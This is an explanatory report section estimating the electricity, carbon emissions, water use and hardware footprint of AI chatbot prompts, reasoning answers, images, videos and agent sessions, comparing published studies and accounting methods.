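Long answers use more energy per token, because the chip has to read a growing store of earlier results and can process fewer of them at once. For one mid-sized model in the Michigan tests, 11 times as many output tokens took 23 times as much energy. Vellaisamy and colleagues found a steeper rise with simpler software. Going from 128 to 8,192 tokens, a 64-fold increase, raised total energy about 300-fold. A calculator with a single rate per token underestimates the energy used by long answers if its rate is based on short ones.

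A tool like PromptFootprint counts only visible words, so it misses reasoning tokens. It would give a 300-token answer the same figure whether or not the model first generated 4,700 hidden tokens. By Oviedo's medians, the answer with hidden tokens uses about 13 times as much energy.

Cached tokens cause the opposite problem, since they are counted but use less energy than their number suggests. When an app sends a conversation to the model again, the server can often reuse the results it stored the last time. The stored results still take up memory, and the chip has to read them for each new token. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) examines records of AI agents doing software work, in which cached tokens outnumbered every other kind. An estimate that included them differed from one based on output tokens alone by a factor of 5.8 to 38, depending on the project. Both estimates were calculated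 from formulas, not measured. The estimated total for all the work was 105 kWh or 248 kWh, depending on the assumed model size.

The size of a token also varies, because each company's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the same sentence differently. Suppose two models each use 0.3 Wh to write the same page, but the first model's tokenizer splits it into 400 tokens and the second's into 500. The second model would appear to use 20% less energy per token, although both used the same amount of electricity. Vellaisamy and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model an input with an exact number of tokens, which works in a laboratory but not for comparing real chatbots.

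Researchers also count different tokens when they calculate energy per token. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) divides total energy by input and output tokens together, while Chung and colleagues divide by output tokens only. For a 300-token reply to 1,200 tokens of input, the first method gives a figure one-fifth as large as the second for the same electricity.

### Does a token cost more to read or to write?

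Most researchers find that output tokens cost more, but they disagree enormously about how much more. Part of the disagreement comes from how many requests the chip was handling:

| Source | Setting | Energy of one output token, in input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ruf and Detyniecki | Measured, one request at a time, efficient software | 750 to 850 |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues | Calculated from measurements, 16 requests at a time | About 40 |
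| Patkar and colleagues | Assumed | 4 |
| *Compression Method Matters* | Assumed | 3 |
| Nvidia benchmarks in Oviedo and colleagues | Calculated from server time, full server | About 1.6 |

As a server fills up and batches more requests together, the energy to write each token (b) falls sharply, but the energy to read each token (a) hardly changes, because reading already keeps the chip busy.

The figure of 1.6 comes from two benchmark results for Llama 3.1 405B. The server generated about 3,660 tokens a second when each request had 500 input and 2,000 output tokens, and 579 a second with 5,000 input and 500 output tokens. Together, these results imply that an output token takes about 1.6 times as much server time as an input token. The same calculation gives 1.7 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The energy ratio may be even closer to one, because processing input draws more power than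 generating output. Commercial services probably lie somewhere in between, because they can't fill their servers to the limit without making people wait.

One estimate assigns more energy to an input token than to an output token. In *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026) calculate the energy of a request without running the model. They estimate how many calculations it needs and how many bits the chip moves from memory, then multiply each by the energy per calculation or per bit measured for H100-class chips. A simplified version, for cases where only the model's size is known, gives an input token 1.2 times the energy of an output token, rising to four times for inputs above 10,240 tokens. The 1.2 figure is an assumption that no experiment in the paper supports.

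Reading a token takes roughly as many calculations as writing one, so an estimate based on counting calculations has the two using about the same energy, with some extra for long inputs. The large gap that other teams measure between reading and writing comes from loading the model's weights. The full version of the estimator includes only a small fraction of the model for this step, loaded once per request. That is a fair approximation when many users share each load, but Vartziotis and colleagues say they assume a single request.

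At their own rate for memory traffic, loading an 8-billion-parameter model once uses about 1.5 joules. Writing 500 tokens for one person would take 500 loads, or about 0.2 Wh. But they check the estimator against a measurement of 0.009 Wh from Caravaca and colleagues, which is possible only if many requests shared each load.

Vartziotis and colleagues report errors of 5% to 27% against those measurements, for requests with 500 tokens in and 500 out:

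| Model size (parameters) | Estimated | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.0118 Wh | 0.0093 Wh | 27% |
| 24 billion | 0.0324 Wh | 0.0263 Wh | 23% |
| 70 billion | 0.171 Wh | 0.179 Wh | 5% |
| 72 billion | 0.171 Wh | 0.233 Wh | 27% |

The team had already tuned the estimator to measurements from the same study. It has six adjustable numbers, and the comparison covers four models. The good match shows that the formula can reproduce these measurements, but is weak evidence that it would predict others well. Vartziotis's team recommends recalibrating it for different chips, software or batch sizes. Relying on model size is also risky, since the models in the last two rows are nearly the same size but differed by 30% in measured energy.

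### Timing the answer instead

Response time is an alternative to token counts because anyone can measure it. If a busy chip draws nearly constant power, multiplying the time by that power should give the energy. Jegham's team used response speed to estimate GPT-4o's energy use but couldn't check the result. In *This Is Taking Too Long*, Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to check such estimates, using two small models that the French company Mistral offers both as downloads and through its paid service. They ran 100 prompts ten times on six kinds of Nvidia chip, eight prompts at a time, and recorded the time and electricity used. Then they sent the same prompts to Mistral's service and timed the replies.

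Mistral's service finished 43% to 54% sooner than the fastest local chip, largely because it produced fewer tokens. For the smaller model, Mistral-7B, it produced about 111,000, compared with 328,000 on the local H100s. The times per token were much closer, and for the larger model, Mistral NeMo, the service's time per token roughly matched those of the H100 and H200. Krupp and colleagues concluded that Mistral probably uses chips of that generation and that time per token is a reasonable proxy for energy.

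The experiment doesn't support the second conclusion, because nobody measured the electricity that Mistral's servers used and, as with Jegham's estimate, the batch size is unknown. The team calculated its final figures by multiplying the number of tokens Mistral returned by the energy per token on a local chip, and used time only to help choose that chip.

The result for Mistral-7B is about 1 Wh per prompt, with answers averaging 1,100 tokens. That is four times Google's median for the Gemini app, even though Mistral-7B fits on one chip. It is also nearly 50 times the energy per output token that Caravaca measured for a model with 8 billion parameters. Small batches and ordinary software on the local machines probably explain most of the gap. Estimating energy from time therefore has the same weakness as estimating it from token counts, because both require knowing how many people shared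 the chip.

### When a token count ranks prompts correctly

Of two short questions to the same model, the one with the longer answer almost certainly uses more energy. Ruf and Detyniecki cite earlier measurements in which energy use had a correlation of 0.85 with response length and only 0.08 with prompt length. Asking the same chatbot for a paragraph instead of a page saves energy, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

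Shortening a prompt saves less energy than the drop in token count would imply. *Compression Method Matters* describes 600 trials with a very small model on a single graphics card, in which shorter prompts cut total tokens by 17.4% but measured energy by only 4.8%. An estimate that counted all tokens equally would have correctly predicted a saving but overstated it more than threefold.

Counting only output tokens can rank requests wrongly by energy use when people paste in long documents. Based on the same two Llama 3.1 405B benchmarks, with a server drawing 7.14 kilowatts and a PUE of 1.2, a request that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500 uses about 2.1 Wh, while one that reads 500 and writes 2,000 uses about 1.3 Wh. On a nearly empty server, the second request would use more, because writing a token would take hundreds of times as much energy as reading one.

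Token counts alone are a poor guide to energy use when comparing different models. Energy per token varied so much in the CLEER tests that a 300-token answer from a large model can use more electricity than a 3,000-token answer from a small one.

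## Which everyday uses cost far more than a short question?

A short question to a chatbot uses around 0.3 Wh, but the same app can often do things that use ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much. Making an image uses about as much energy as a few short questions. A long document, or a hard problem given to a reasoning model, usually takes at least a few Wh. A short video can take from a few Wh to several hundred, and a task given to an agent often takes tens or hundreds of Wh.

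Most of the measurements behind these numbers come from open models, which researchers can run on their own metered machines. They usually count only the energy the chips use. At Google's ratio of total to chip energy, the whole system would use about 1.7 times as much. Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that one open model can need 300 times as much energy as another for some tasks.

In the best-known comparison, a May 2025 investigation, James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart of MIT Technology Review estimated that a text reply takes 114 to 6,706 joules (0.03 to 1.9 Wh), depending largely on the size of the model. They estimated that a five-second video takes about 3.4 million joules (nearly 950 Wh), which TechRadar's *You'll be as annoyed as me when you learn how much energy* compares to running a microwave for over an hour. The video takes more than 700 times as much energy as a high-quality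 image, according to Tech Newsday's *AI workloads driving surge in data centre electricity use, report finds* (2026), so the image takes 1.35 Wh at most. These estimates include cooling and other overhead, according to Masley's *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*. Willison (2025) notes that the companies' secrecy kept O'Donnell and Crownhart from producing definitive numbers.

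### Long documents

When someone uploads a report and asks for a summary, the model has to read every token before it can answer. A 7,500-word report is about 10,000 tokens. At the rate Patkar and colleagues assumed for GPT-4o, reading it takes 2.1 Wh. The two Nvidia benchmarks for Llama 3.1 405B imply about 3.6 Wh. At these rates, a 75,000-word book would take 21 or 36 Wh. Epoch AI's February 2025 article gave similar estimates of 2.5 Wh for 10,000 tokens and almost 40 Wh for 100,000. All of these figures are calculated from assumed or benchmark speeds, not measured on a commercial chatbot reading a file.

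A second question about the same document should use much less energy while the document's tokens are still cached. If the user comes back the next day, the model may have to process the whole document again.

Photos and video clips take more energy to process than text. Chung and colleagues found that models answering questions about an image used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as models answering questions about text, and 1.3 to 15 times as much for a video. With a small model, the main problem was that the server's ordinary processor couldn't cut the pictures into pieces fast enough for the GPU, which had spare memory but too few requests to work on.

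### Reasoning answers

The Michigan group also runs ML.ENERGY, a public leaderboard of measured energy use. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced a new version in February with reasoning tasks and Nvidia's B200 chips. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, used a median of 7.45 Wh per answer on B200 chips and wrote an average of 11,287 tokens, or roughly 8,500 words. That is about 30 times Google's median energy use for a text prompt, or about 50 times if the rest of the system adds proportionally as much as it does at Google. It is also nearly twice the 3.91 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues estimate for a typical long answer.

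Oviedo's team converted the 7.45 Wh to 20.9 Wh for the older H100 chip by multiplying it by 2.8, on the assumption that the newer chip is 2.8 times as fast. This probably overstates the difference in energy use, because the newer chip also draws more power.

DeepSeek-R1 is at the high end for energy use. Across all the models Chung's group tested, a science answer took 4,625 joules on average (1.3 Wh), compared with 184 joules (0.05 Wh) for an ordinary chat reply. The science answers took 25 times as much energy because they were ten times as long and each token took about two and a half times as much energy, as tends to happen with long answers.

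But that comparison is between hard science questions and casual chat, so it doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the question. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* avoids this problem by giving the same model the same questions with its thinking mode on and off. Across 44 such pairs, thinking multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. These were test questions in mathematics, coding and similar subjects, where a model probably writes out some working even with thinking off. The increase could be larger for a simple question that a model would otherwise answer in one line.

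The extra energy often improved scores only slightly. Thinking raised the median score by 4.5 points out of 100, and eight of the 44 models scored lower with it on. Part of the reason was a limit on answer length, which cut off 17% of the thinking answers and 3% of the others. Raising the limit improved scores in mathematics and coding but took up to 6.1 times as much energy. In each of the three size classes, a model without thinking came within five points of the best score using a quarter to a sixth of the energy. Science News describes a study by Dauner in which a standard model was about as accurate as a reasoning model and caused less than a third of the carbon emissions.

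### Why some test results are so high

AI Energy Score, a rating project led by researchers at Hugging Face and Salesforce, reports much higher energy use for reasoning. In its December 2025 tests, SmolLM3, a model with only 3 billion parameters, used 12.8 Wh per reasoning answer. That is more than ML.ENERGY measured for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

The difference comes mostly from batching. AI Energy Score runs 1,000 prompts through each model on H100 chips, repeats this ten times and counts the chips' energy. It gives the chip only one prompt at a time so that every model runs under the same conditions, but this leaves most of an H100 unused when the model is small.

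*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, an Oxford study, ran seven model set-ups on a server with eight H100s, first with the server full and then with a single request at a time. With one request, the server produced text 11 times more slowly but drew only a third less power. Each token therefore took 6.6 times as much energy on average, and between 2.9 and 18.5 times as much in individual tests.

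The gap can be even larger for ordinary chat. AI Energy Score's result for Llama 3.1 70B, as adjusted by Oviedo's team, was about 1 Wh per answer, at least 20 times the results from busy servers. The higher number is fair for one person running the model alone on an H100, but it is a poor guide to how much energy a commercial chatbot uses.

On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, SmolLM3 used about 700 times as much energy with reasoning as without, and Qwen3-0.6B used 46 times as much. The lack of batching doesn't explain these gaps, since both kinds of answer were tested the same way. The ordinary answers must have been very short. SmolLM3 used 0.018 Wh for each, which would keep an idling H100 on for about half a second, long enough to generate perhaps a few dozen tokens. The ratio therefore compares a long chain of reasoning with a sentence or two.

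An average of such ratios depends heavily on which models are compared. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) reported that reasoning models used 100 times as much energy as others in this study, but the version Fortune published a day later under the same title (Metz and Bass, 2025) gives 30 times. Oxford's 3.7-fold increase for a hard question and Michigan's 25-fold gap between a hard question and casual chat are better guides for someone deciding whether to switch on a thinking mode.

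### Images

Most image generators that researchers have measured are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it in each denoising step until a picture appears. Every step runs the whole model, so the number of steps can affect energy use more than the model's size does. Chung's group found a 20-fold range in energy use between image models. Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it took 50 steps instead of 28.

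In February 2025 AI Energy Score measured 12 open image models, which used 0.19 to 1.6 Wh of chip energy per image. MIT Technology Review's figure falls within that range. Stable Diffusion XL used the most, and its "turbo" version, built to work in far fewer steps, used less than a quarter as much.

Generating an image uses roughly as much energy as one to seven text prompts, and less than many reasoning answers. But people often ask for several versions, and each one uses that much energy again. These estimates come from older open models. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published a figure for images, so the energy used to make one in Gemini or ChatGPT in 2026 is unknown.

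### Short videos

A video model works in a similar way but has to produce dozens of frames that fit together. For *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) ran seven open models on a single H100 GPU at their default settings. The smallest, AnimateDiff, used 0.14 Wh for a clip of less than two seconds. For clips of about five seconds, LTX-Video used 3.7 Wh and the larger version of WAN2.1 used 415 Wh over 31 minutes. These totals include the server's processor and memory.

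Longer videos use disproportionately more energy because of how these models keep frames consistent. WAN2.1 divides a clip into tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture over a few frames:

Tokens = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)

A video clip of 81 frames at 720 by 1,280 pixels comes to about 76,500 tokens, and the model compares each token with all the others in every denoising step. At this size, those comparisons make up most of the work. Doubling the clip's length almost doubles the tokens and nearly quadruples the comparisons. Doubling both the height and the width gives four times as many tokens and up to 16 times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of steps only doubles the energy.

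Delavande and colleagues tested this on the smaller WAN2.1 with clips of up to 100 frames. On average, the measured energy was within 7% of the prediction for length and 12% for resolution. The rule applies to a clip that the model generates in one go. If a service makes a longer video by joining separate clips, the energy should grow only in proportion to the number of clips.

The January 2026 measurements from Michigan fit the same pattern. Chung's group found that generating a video on B200 chips used 7 to 322 Wh. The larger WAN2.1 used roughly 80 Wh at a resolution of 480 by 832. In Delavande's test it used 360 Wh of chip energy at 720 by 1,280, which is 2.3 times as many pixels. If the clips were equally long, energy use would rise 5.3-fold under the squared rule, and the actual gap is 4.5-fold. Batching explains little of the difference, because a single video is enough work to keep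 a chip busy.

MIT Technology Review's figure of 950 Wh is high compared with both studies, even after allowing for cooling and other overhead. It better represents the energy needed for a demanding video than for a typical one. None of these tests included closed video generators such as Google's Veo.

### Tasks given to an agent

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question once, an agent works in a loop until its task is done. The model reads the instructions and chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the session record, and the model then rereads the whole record to choose its next action.

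The amount of reading therefore grows much faster than the record. Suppose a task starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and every step adds 2,000. At step 50 the record is 118,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 3.5 million tokens over all 50 steps. If it had finished after 25 steps, it would have read 1.1 million, about a third as much.

In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the summer of 2026. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens, or about 230,000 per call. About 96% of the tokens were cached ones that the agent reread, and only 0.4% were text or code that it wrote.

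Hausfather's central estimate for Claude Code was 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh, and about 600 Wh for a median session. The prompt figure is about 600 times Google's median for a text prompt. Claude Code records the exact number of tokens but not the energy, so he applied three published sets of energy rates. He assumed that rereading a cached token takes 10% as much energy as reading a new one, based on the ratio of Anthropic's prices, and also tried 1% and 25%.

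Hausfather compares his median session with several other estimates:

| Estimate | Model calls | Tokens | Energy | Wh per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Couch, median Claude Code session | 24 | 592,000 | 41 Wh | 0.07 |
| Hausfather, median Claude Code session | Over 100 | About 10 million | 600 Wh | 0.06 |
| Masley's calculator, Claude Opus agent session | Not given | 100,000 | 459 Wh | 4.6 |
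| Watershed, generic agent task | 5 to 50 | Not given | 50 to 500 Wh | Not given |

Hausfather attributes the differences to how people use agents. That explains the gap with Couch's estimate, which uses almost the same energy per token, because Hausfather's sessions were about 17 times as long. It doesn't explain the gap with Masley's estimate, which is more than 60 times higher per token. Masley's 100,000 tokens may leave out text the agent rereads. Watershed, a company that helps businesses account for emissions, gives a range that includes Hausfather's figure per prompt, but this is weak support because his central estimate uses Watershed's energy rates.

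Hausfather says he uses these tools more than most people, and some of his total comes from large data analyses that run several agents at once. Couch's 41 Wh is probably a closer estimate for a smaller job, such as fixing a single program. Hausfather also found that adding up the token totals in Claude Code's logs gives about 2.2 times the true count, because the same totals appear on several lines, so estimates from these logs can easily be too high.

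### The uses ranked

| Use | Energy | Date and method | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 0.24 Wh | May 2025, Google's measurement, median | Whole system |
| Image | 0.19 to 1.6 Wh | February 2025, AI Energy Score, 12 open models | Chips only |
| 10,000-token document | 2 to 4 Wh | Calculated from 2025 and 2026 estimates and benchmarks | Servers and cooling |
| Reasoning answer | 1.3 Wh on average, 7.45 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 | Early 2026, ML.ENERGY, open models on full servers | Chips only |
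| 100,000-token document | 20 to 40 Wh | Calculated as above | Servers and cooling |
| Five-second video | 3.7 to 415 Wh | September 2025, Delavande and colleagues, open models | Chips, processor and memory |
| Agent session | 41 to 600 Wh | 2026, token logs and assumed energy rates | Data center electricity |

The ranges overlap, so the order isn't fixed. A small video model can use less than a large model reasoning through a hard problem.

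### Free and paid services

Free services offer several of these uses, even though they take far more resources than a short question. By the end of 2025, the free version of ChatGPT accepted uploaded files, made a few images a day and sometimes used a reasoning model, all within limits. DeepSeek offered its R1 reasoning model free in its own app. Video generation was mostly for paying users, although Microsoft offered free five-second clips through Bing. Claude Code required a subscription or payment by the token, while Google offered a coding agent free up to a daily limit. Companies change these limits often.

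The limits have more to do with the price of chips than the price of electricity. In the Oxford study's example, the chips for a given workload cost $24,000 to $34,000, while the electricity to run them cost at most $1,700 a year. But a task that occupies a chip for longer usually uses more electricity too, so rationing chip time also tends to keep free users away from long videos and long agent sessions.

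## How much carbon, water and hardware go with the electricity?

The same prompt on the same machines causes about seven times as much carbon dioxide in Poland as in Finland, because Polish power stations burn far more coal and gas. A grid's carbon intensity is the number of grams of carbon dioxide emitted for each kilowatt-hour it supplies. Converting a prompt's electricity into emissions takes one multiplication:

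Emissions (g) = electricity (kWh) × carbon intensity (g per kWh)

Most published figures also cover other greenhouse gases, such as methane, converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

Arcep (2026), the French communications regulator, lists the average carbon intensity of electricity in 2024 as 80 g per kWh in Finland, 352 g in Ireland, 581 g in Poland and 445 g worldwide. Google's median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 Wh (0.00024 kWh), so generating the electricity for it emits about 0.11 g of carbon at the world average.

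In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, Wickham (2026) uses the 2023 US average of 348 g, which may be too low for data centers because they cluster in particular states. In *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?*, Masley starts from a similar average (370 g) and adds 48% because American data centers run on dirtier electricity than the country as a whole. The Sustainable AI Group's CLEER dashboard defaults to 640 g, which represents a data center with its own gas generators.

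| Electricity supply | Grams per kWh | Emissions from 0.24 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 80 | 0.02 g |
| United States, average | 348 | 0.08 g |
| World, average | 445 | 0.11 g |
| United States, data centers (Masley) | 548 | 0.13 g |
| Poland | 581 | 0.14 g |
| On-site gas generators | 640 | 0.15 g |

Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) makes the same comparison for Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. On identical hardware, a typical request emits about 0.4 g in Sweden, 1.6 g in Ireland, 2.5 g in Germany and 3.2 g in Texas. Berget AI is a Swedish company that sells access to AI models, so it benefits from this result, but the ranking follows directly from the carbon intensity of each grid. The Irish figure corresponds to about 4.5 Wh, so the typical request here is much larger than a short question.

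### Google's 0.03 grams, counted two ways

Google reports that its median prompt emits 0.03 g, compared with 0.11 g for an average grid. Most of the difference comes from the accounting method. Under the location-based method, a company multiplies its electricity use by the average intensity of the grids where its sites are. Under the market-based method, it can also count the clean electricity it has contracted to buy, which lowers the intensity.

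Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based method but also gave the numbers needed for the location-based one. In 2024 the grids that supplied Google's data centers averaged 345 g of CO2e per kWh, and the company's clean-energy purchases reduced that by 251 g to 94 g. They then added 0.010 g per prompt, nearly all of it for making the hardware.

| Method | Electricity | Hardware | Total per prompt |
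|---|---|---|---|
| Market-based (94 g per kWh) | 0.023 g | 0.010 g | 0.03 g |
| Location-based (345 g per kWh) | 0.083 g | 0.010 g | 0.09 g |

Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, who made the 2023 estimate of 3 Wh, think Google should have published the location-based total too. Ren called that total "the groundtruth" in an interview for Calma's Verge article, *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*.

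The argument for the market-based method is that paying for a new wind farm is useful, and the location-based method gives a company almost no credit for it. But a contract with a wind farm doesn't change which power stations are running when someone sends a prompt, and it may cover electricity that the wind farm would have produced anyway. *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, by the French climate consultancy Carbone 4, argues that the current rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up the move away from fossil fuels.

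Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* covers the 2025 figures of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's electricity and other purchased energy caused 15.1 million tonnes of emissions by the location-based method, but only 2.8 million by the market-based method, which counts clean-energy purchases. Those purchases removed 93% of the emissions in North America but only 16% in the Asia-Pacific region. The market-based figure for a prompt therefore depends heavily on which continent's servers answer it, and a worldwide average hides this. Outside Europe, no published grid averages exclude the clean power that companies have already claimed, so two customers can end up counting the same electricity.

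Dividing those emissions by Alphabet's total energy use gives about 344 g per kWh by location and 64 g after purchases. At these rates, the electricity for a 0.24 Wh prompt would still emit 0.083 g by location, but the market-based figure would fall by about a third, from 0.023 g to 0.015 g. Google could report that fall even though the grids were no cleaner.

Google reported that a median prompt's carbon footprint fell 44-fold in a year while its energy use fell 33-fold. The footprint comparison uses market-based carbon intensity, which fell from 135 g to 94 g per kWh. Location-based intensity fell only from 366 g to 345 g per kWh. Using that measure, emissions from the prompt's electricity still fell about 35-fold.

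### Cooling water and power-station water

Google's water figure for the median prompt is 0.26 mL, or about five drops. It covers water that evaporates while cooling the data center. The industry measures this by water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing equipment. Google's average was 1.15 litres in 2024. Without the building's overhead, the prompt uses about 0.22 Wh, and multiplying by 1.15 gives 0.25 mL. (Google's unrounded numbers give 0.26.)

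Microsoft and Amazon evaporate less water on site. Wickham lists 0.27 litres per kWh for Microsoft and 0.12 for Amazon, so the same prompt would use about 0.06 mL in a Microsoft data center or 0.03 mL in an Amazon one.

Google's figure leaves out the water that power stations use. Plants that burn coal or gas, and nuclear plants, boil water to drive turbines and evaporate more of it for cooling. Ren accused Google of "hiding the critical information", and de Vries-Gao called its figure "the tip of the iceberg". Off-site water is the prompt's whole 0.24 Wh multiplied by the power stations' water use per kWh, and researchers disagree about that rate:

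| Source of the rate | Litres per kWh | Off-site water | Total with Google's 0.26 mL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickham, from a 2018 study | 2.2 | 0.53 mL | 0.8 mL |
| Jegham and colleagues, US average | 3.14 | 0.75 mL | 1.0 mL |
| Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* | 4.52 | 1.08 mL | 1.3 mL |

Masley's total is 1.62 mL because he rounds the prompt's electricity use up to 0.3 Wh. Wickham thinks even 2.2 litres is probably too high now, since solar and wind power need no cooling water and supply more of the grid than they did in 2018. According to PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information*, the International Energy Agency estimates that 60% of data centers' water use is off-site. At that share, the prompt's total would be 0.65 mL. Including power stations therefore raises Google's five drops to between 13 and 27.

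Google's engineers also wrote that 0.26 mL is orders of magnitude below earlier estimates, one of which was 10 to 50 mL for a medium-length response from GPT-3, a 2020 model. Ren, who co-wrote the paper with that estimate, objects that it includes off-site water and describes averages, not a median. He is right that the two figures aren't comparable, but including off-site water would multiply Google's figure by five at most, and 50 mL is about 190 times as much. At the water rates Jegham's team uses for Microsoft's data centers, 10 to 50 mL corresponds to 3 to 15 Wh of electricity, so most of the difference between the estimates comes from the energy per answer.

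A millilitre of water also matters more in a dry place than in a wet one, which a per-prompt average can't show. Google plans to cool new data centers in water-stressed areas with air during normal operation. Its total water consumption still rose 34% in 2025, to 10.9 billion gallons, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Off-site water evaporates at the power station, which may draw on a different river from the data center.

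### What making the hardware adds

Making a chip takes a lot of energy and causes emissions before the chip answers any prompts. Researchers spread these emissions over the chip's working life. Arcep cites an estimate of 150 kg of carbon dioxide for making one Nvidia A100. If the chip runs continuously for three years, that comes to 5.7 g an hour, or 0.0016 g a second. Epoch AI calculates that an ordinary GPT-4o answer uses about one second of a chip's time. Google's figure of 0.010 g per prompt is higher, partly because it covers the rest of the server as well. If an operator replaced its chips after 18 months, or left them idle half the time, each prompt's share would double.

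Hardware accounts for 30% of the median Gemini prompt's emissions by the market-based method and 11% by the location-based one. The hardware emissions are the same in both cases, but the market-based method counts clean-energy purchases, which lower the emissions attributed to electricity. Arcep attributes 70% to 90% of AI chips' lifetime emissions to running them, which is consistent with the location-based share.

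Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents the most complete published assessment of a commercial chatbot. It is a life-cycle assessment, which counts impacts from making the equipment to disposing of it. The French AI company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed the results. A 400-token answer from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, causes 1.14 g of emissions by the location-based method and uses 45 mL of water.

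It also depletes minerals equivalent to 0.16 mg of antimony, a scarce element that assessors use as a common unit. Mistral equates this to mining 0.07 mg of gold. In the assessment, making, transporting and disposing of servers accounts for 61% of mineral depletion over the whole life cycle, but only 11% of emissions and 5% of water use.

Mistral's 1.14 g is 38 times Google's published figure and 12 times Google's location-based figure. Google's median prompt may be shorter than 400 tokens, and its models and servers may be more efficient, but neither company has published enough to tell. Mistral's carbon and water figures are also hard to reconcile. At the world's average carbon intensity, 1.14 g corresponds to at most 2.6 Wh, while at Jegham's water rates, 45 mL corresponds to about 13 Wh. A very clean grid would explain the difference, since 13 Wh in Finland emits about 1 g, but Mistral's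 announcement doesn't include the amount or source of the electricity used per answer.

Google's total emissions rose 18% in 2025, the largest annual increase it has reported, and Axios attributes this mainly to the manufacture of AI chips and servers. The category that includes servers and new buildings came to 9 million tonnes, more than three times the market-based emissions from purchased energy. Company accounts count the emissions from making a server in the year of purchase, whereas a per-prompt figure spreads them over several years. Google's 2025 total therefore includes emissions from making servers that will also handle prompts in later years.

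### Sharing out the training

Sharing out training emissions in the same way requires a guess at the number of prompts. In *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query*, Kron (2026) estimates that training GPT-4 emitted about 10,000 tonnes, based on estimates ranging from 4,200 to 15,000. OpenAI handled 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025, which Kron calculates as 3.4 a day for each weekly user. Applying that rate to ChatGPT's growing number of users over the 25 months when GPT-4 was its main model gives 1.4 trillion queries.

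Ten thousand tonnes divided by 1.4 trillion is 0.007 g per query, less than a tenth of the location-based total for Google's median prompt. (Kron prints a value a thousand times smaller, because he labels kilograms as grams.) Kron assumes that every ChatGPT query went to GPT-4, though he acknowledges that many didn't. If only one in ten did, each GPT-4 query's share would be 0.07 g, nearly as much as the emissions from the electricity for Google's prompt.

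Mistral's assessment puts the carbon footprint of its Large 2 model at 20,400 tonnes "after 18 months of usage". The announcement describes this as coming from training, while The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* takes it to also include the answers users received. The breakdown doesn't settle this, because it gives training and inference a combined share of 85.5%, which Willison (2025) called "a little frustrating". If all 20,400 tonnes came from training, Le Chat would have to write about 18 billion answers of 400 tokens before its answers caused as much carbon as training.

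The number of prompts matters far more than the uncertainty in either total:

| Prompts over the model's life | Share of 10,000 tonnes (GPT-4) | Share of 20,400 tonnes (Mistral Large 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 g | 20 g |
| 100 billion | 0.1 g | 0.2 g |
| 1.4 trillion | 0.007 g | 0.015 g |

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), which proposes a method for companies that want to report their AI emissions, notes that there is no standard rule for dividing up emissions from training or hardware. Providers also keep confidential the number of tokens a model processes over its life. The paper recommends collecting data on inference first, because training accounts for a relatively small share of emissions from widely used models. That is true of the final training run, but it is less certain when experiments and unreleased models are also counted, as they are in Epoch AI's 0.6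 Wh estimate.

### Why estimates per million tokens differ ninefold

Heavy AI users often see a token count instead of a number of prompts, so some researchers publish emissions per million tokens. Kron's method gives 0.44 kg per million tokens. In November 2026, Wickham, a data scientist, estimated 0.05 kg for his own coding agents.

Kron estimates emissions from the number of calculations a model performs. He assumes that GPT-4 uses 220 billion parameters, and therefore 440 billion calculations, for each token. He also assumes 1,000 g of emissions per billion billion calculations, near the top of a range that Google researchers found for their own chips, which gives 0.00044 g per token. Wickham bases his estimate on the electricity used by a server with eight of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips running Kimi K3. At 75% load, the server draws 17.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and processes 93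 billion tokens a month. This is 0.14 kWh per million tokens, which he multiplies by the US average of 348 g of emissions per kWh.

The grid explains almost none of the difference between Kron's and Wickham's estimates. Kron checks his result with Epoch AI's method, which puts a 30,000-token query at about 39 Wh, or 1.3 kWh per million tokens. His emissions estimate therefore works out to about 340 g per kWh, nearly the same as Wickham's. Hardware, which only Kron includes, also explains little, since it makes up only about a tenth of the range he draws on. Both leave out training.

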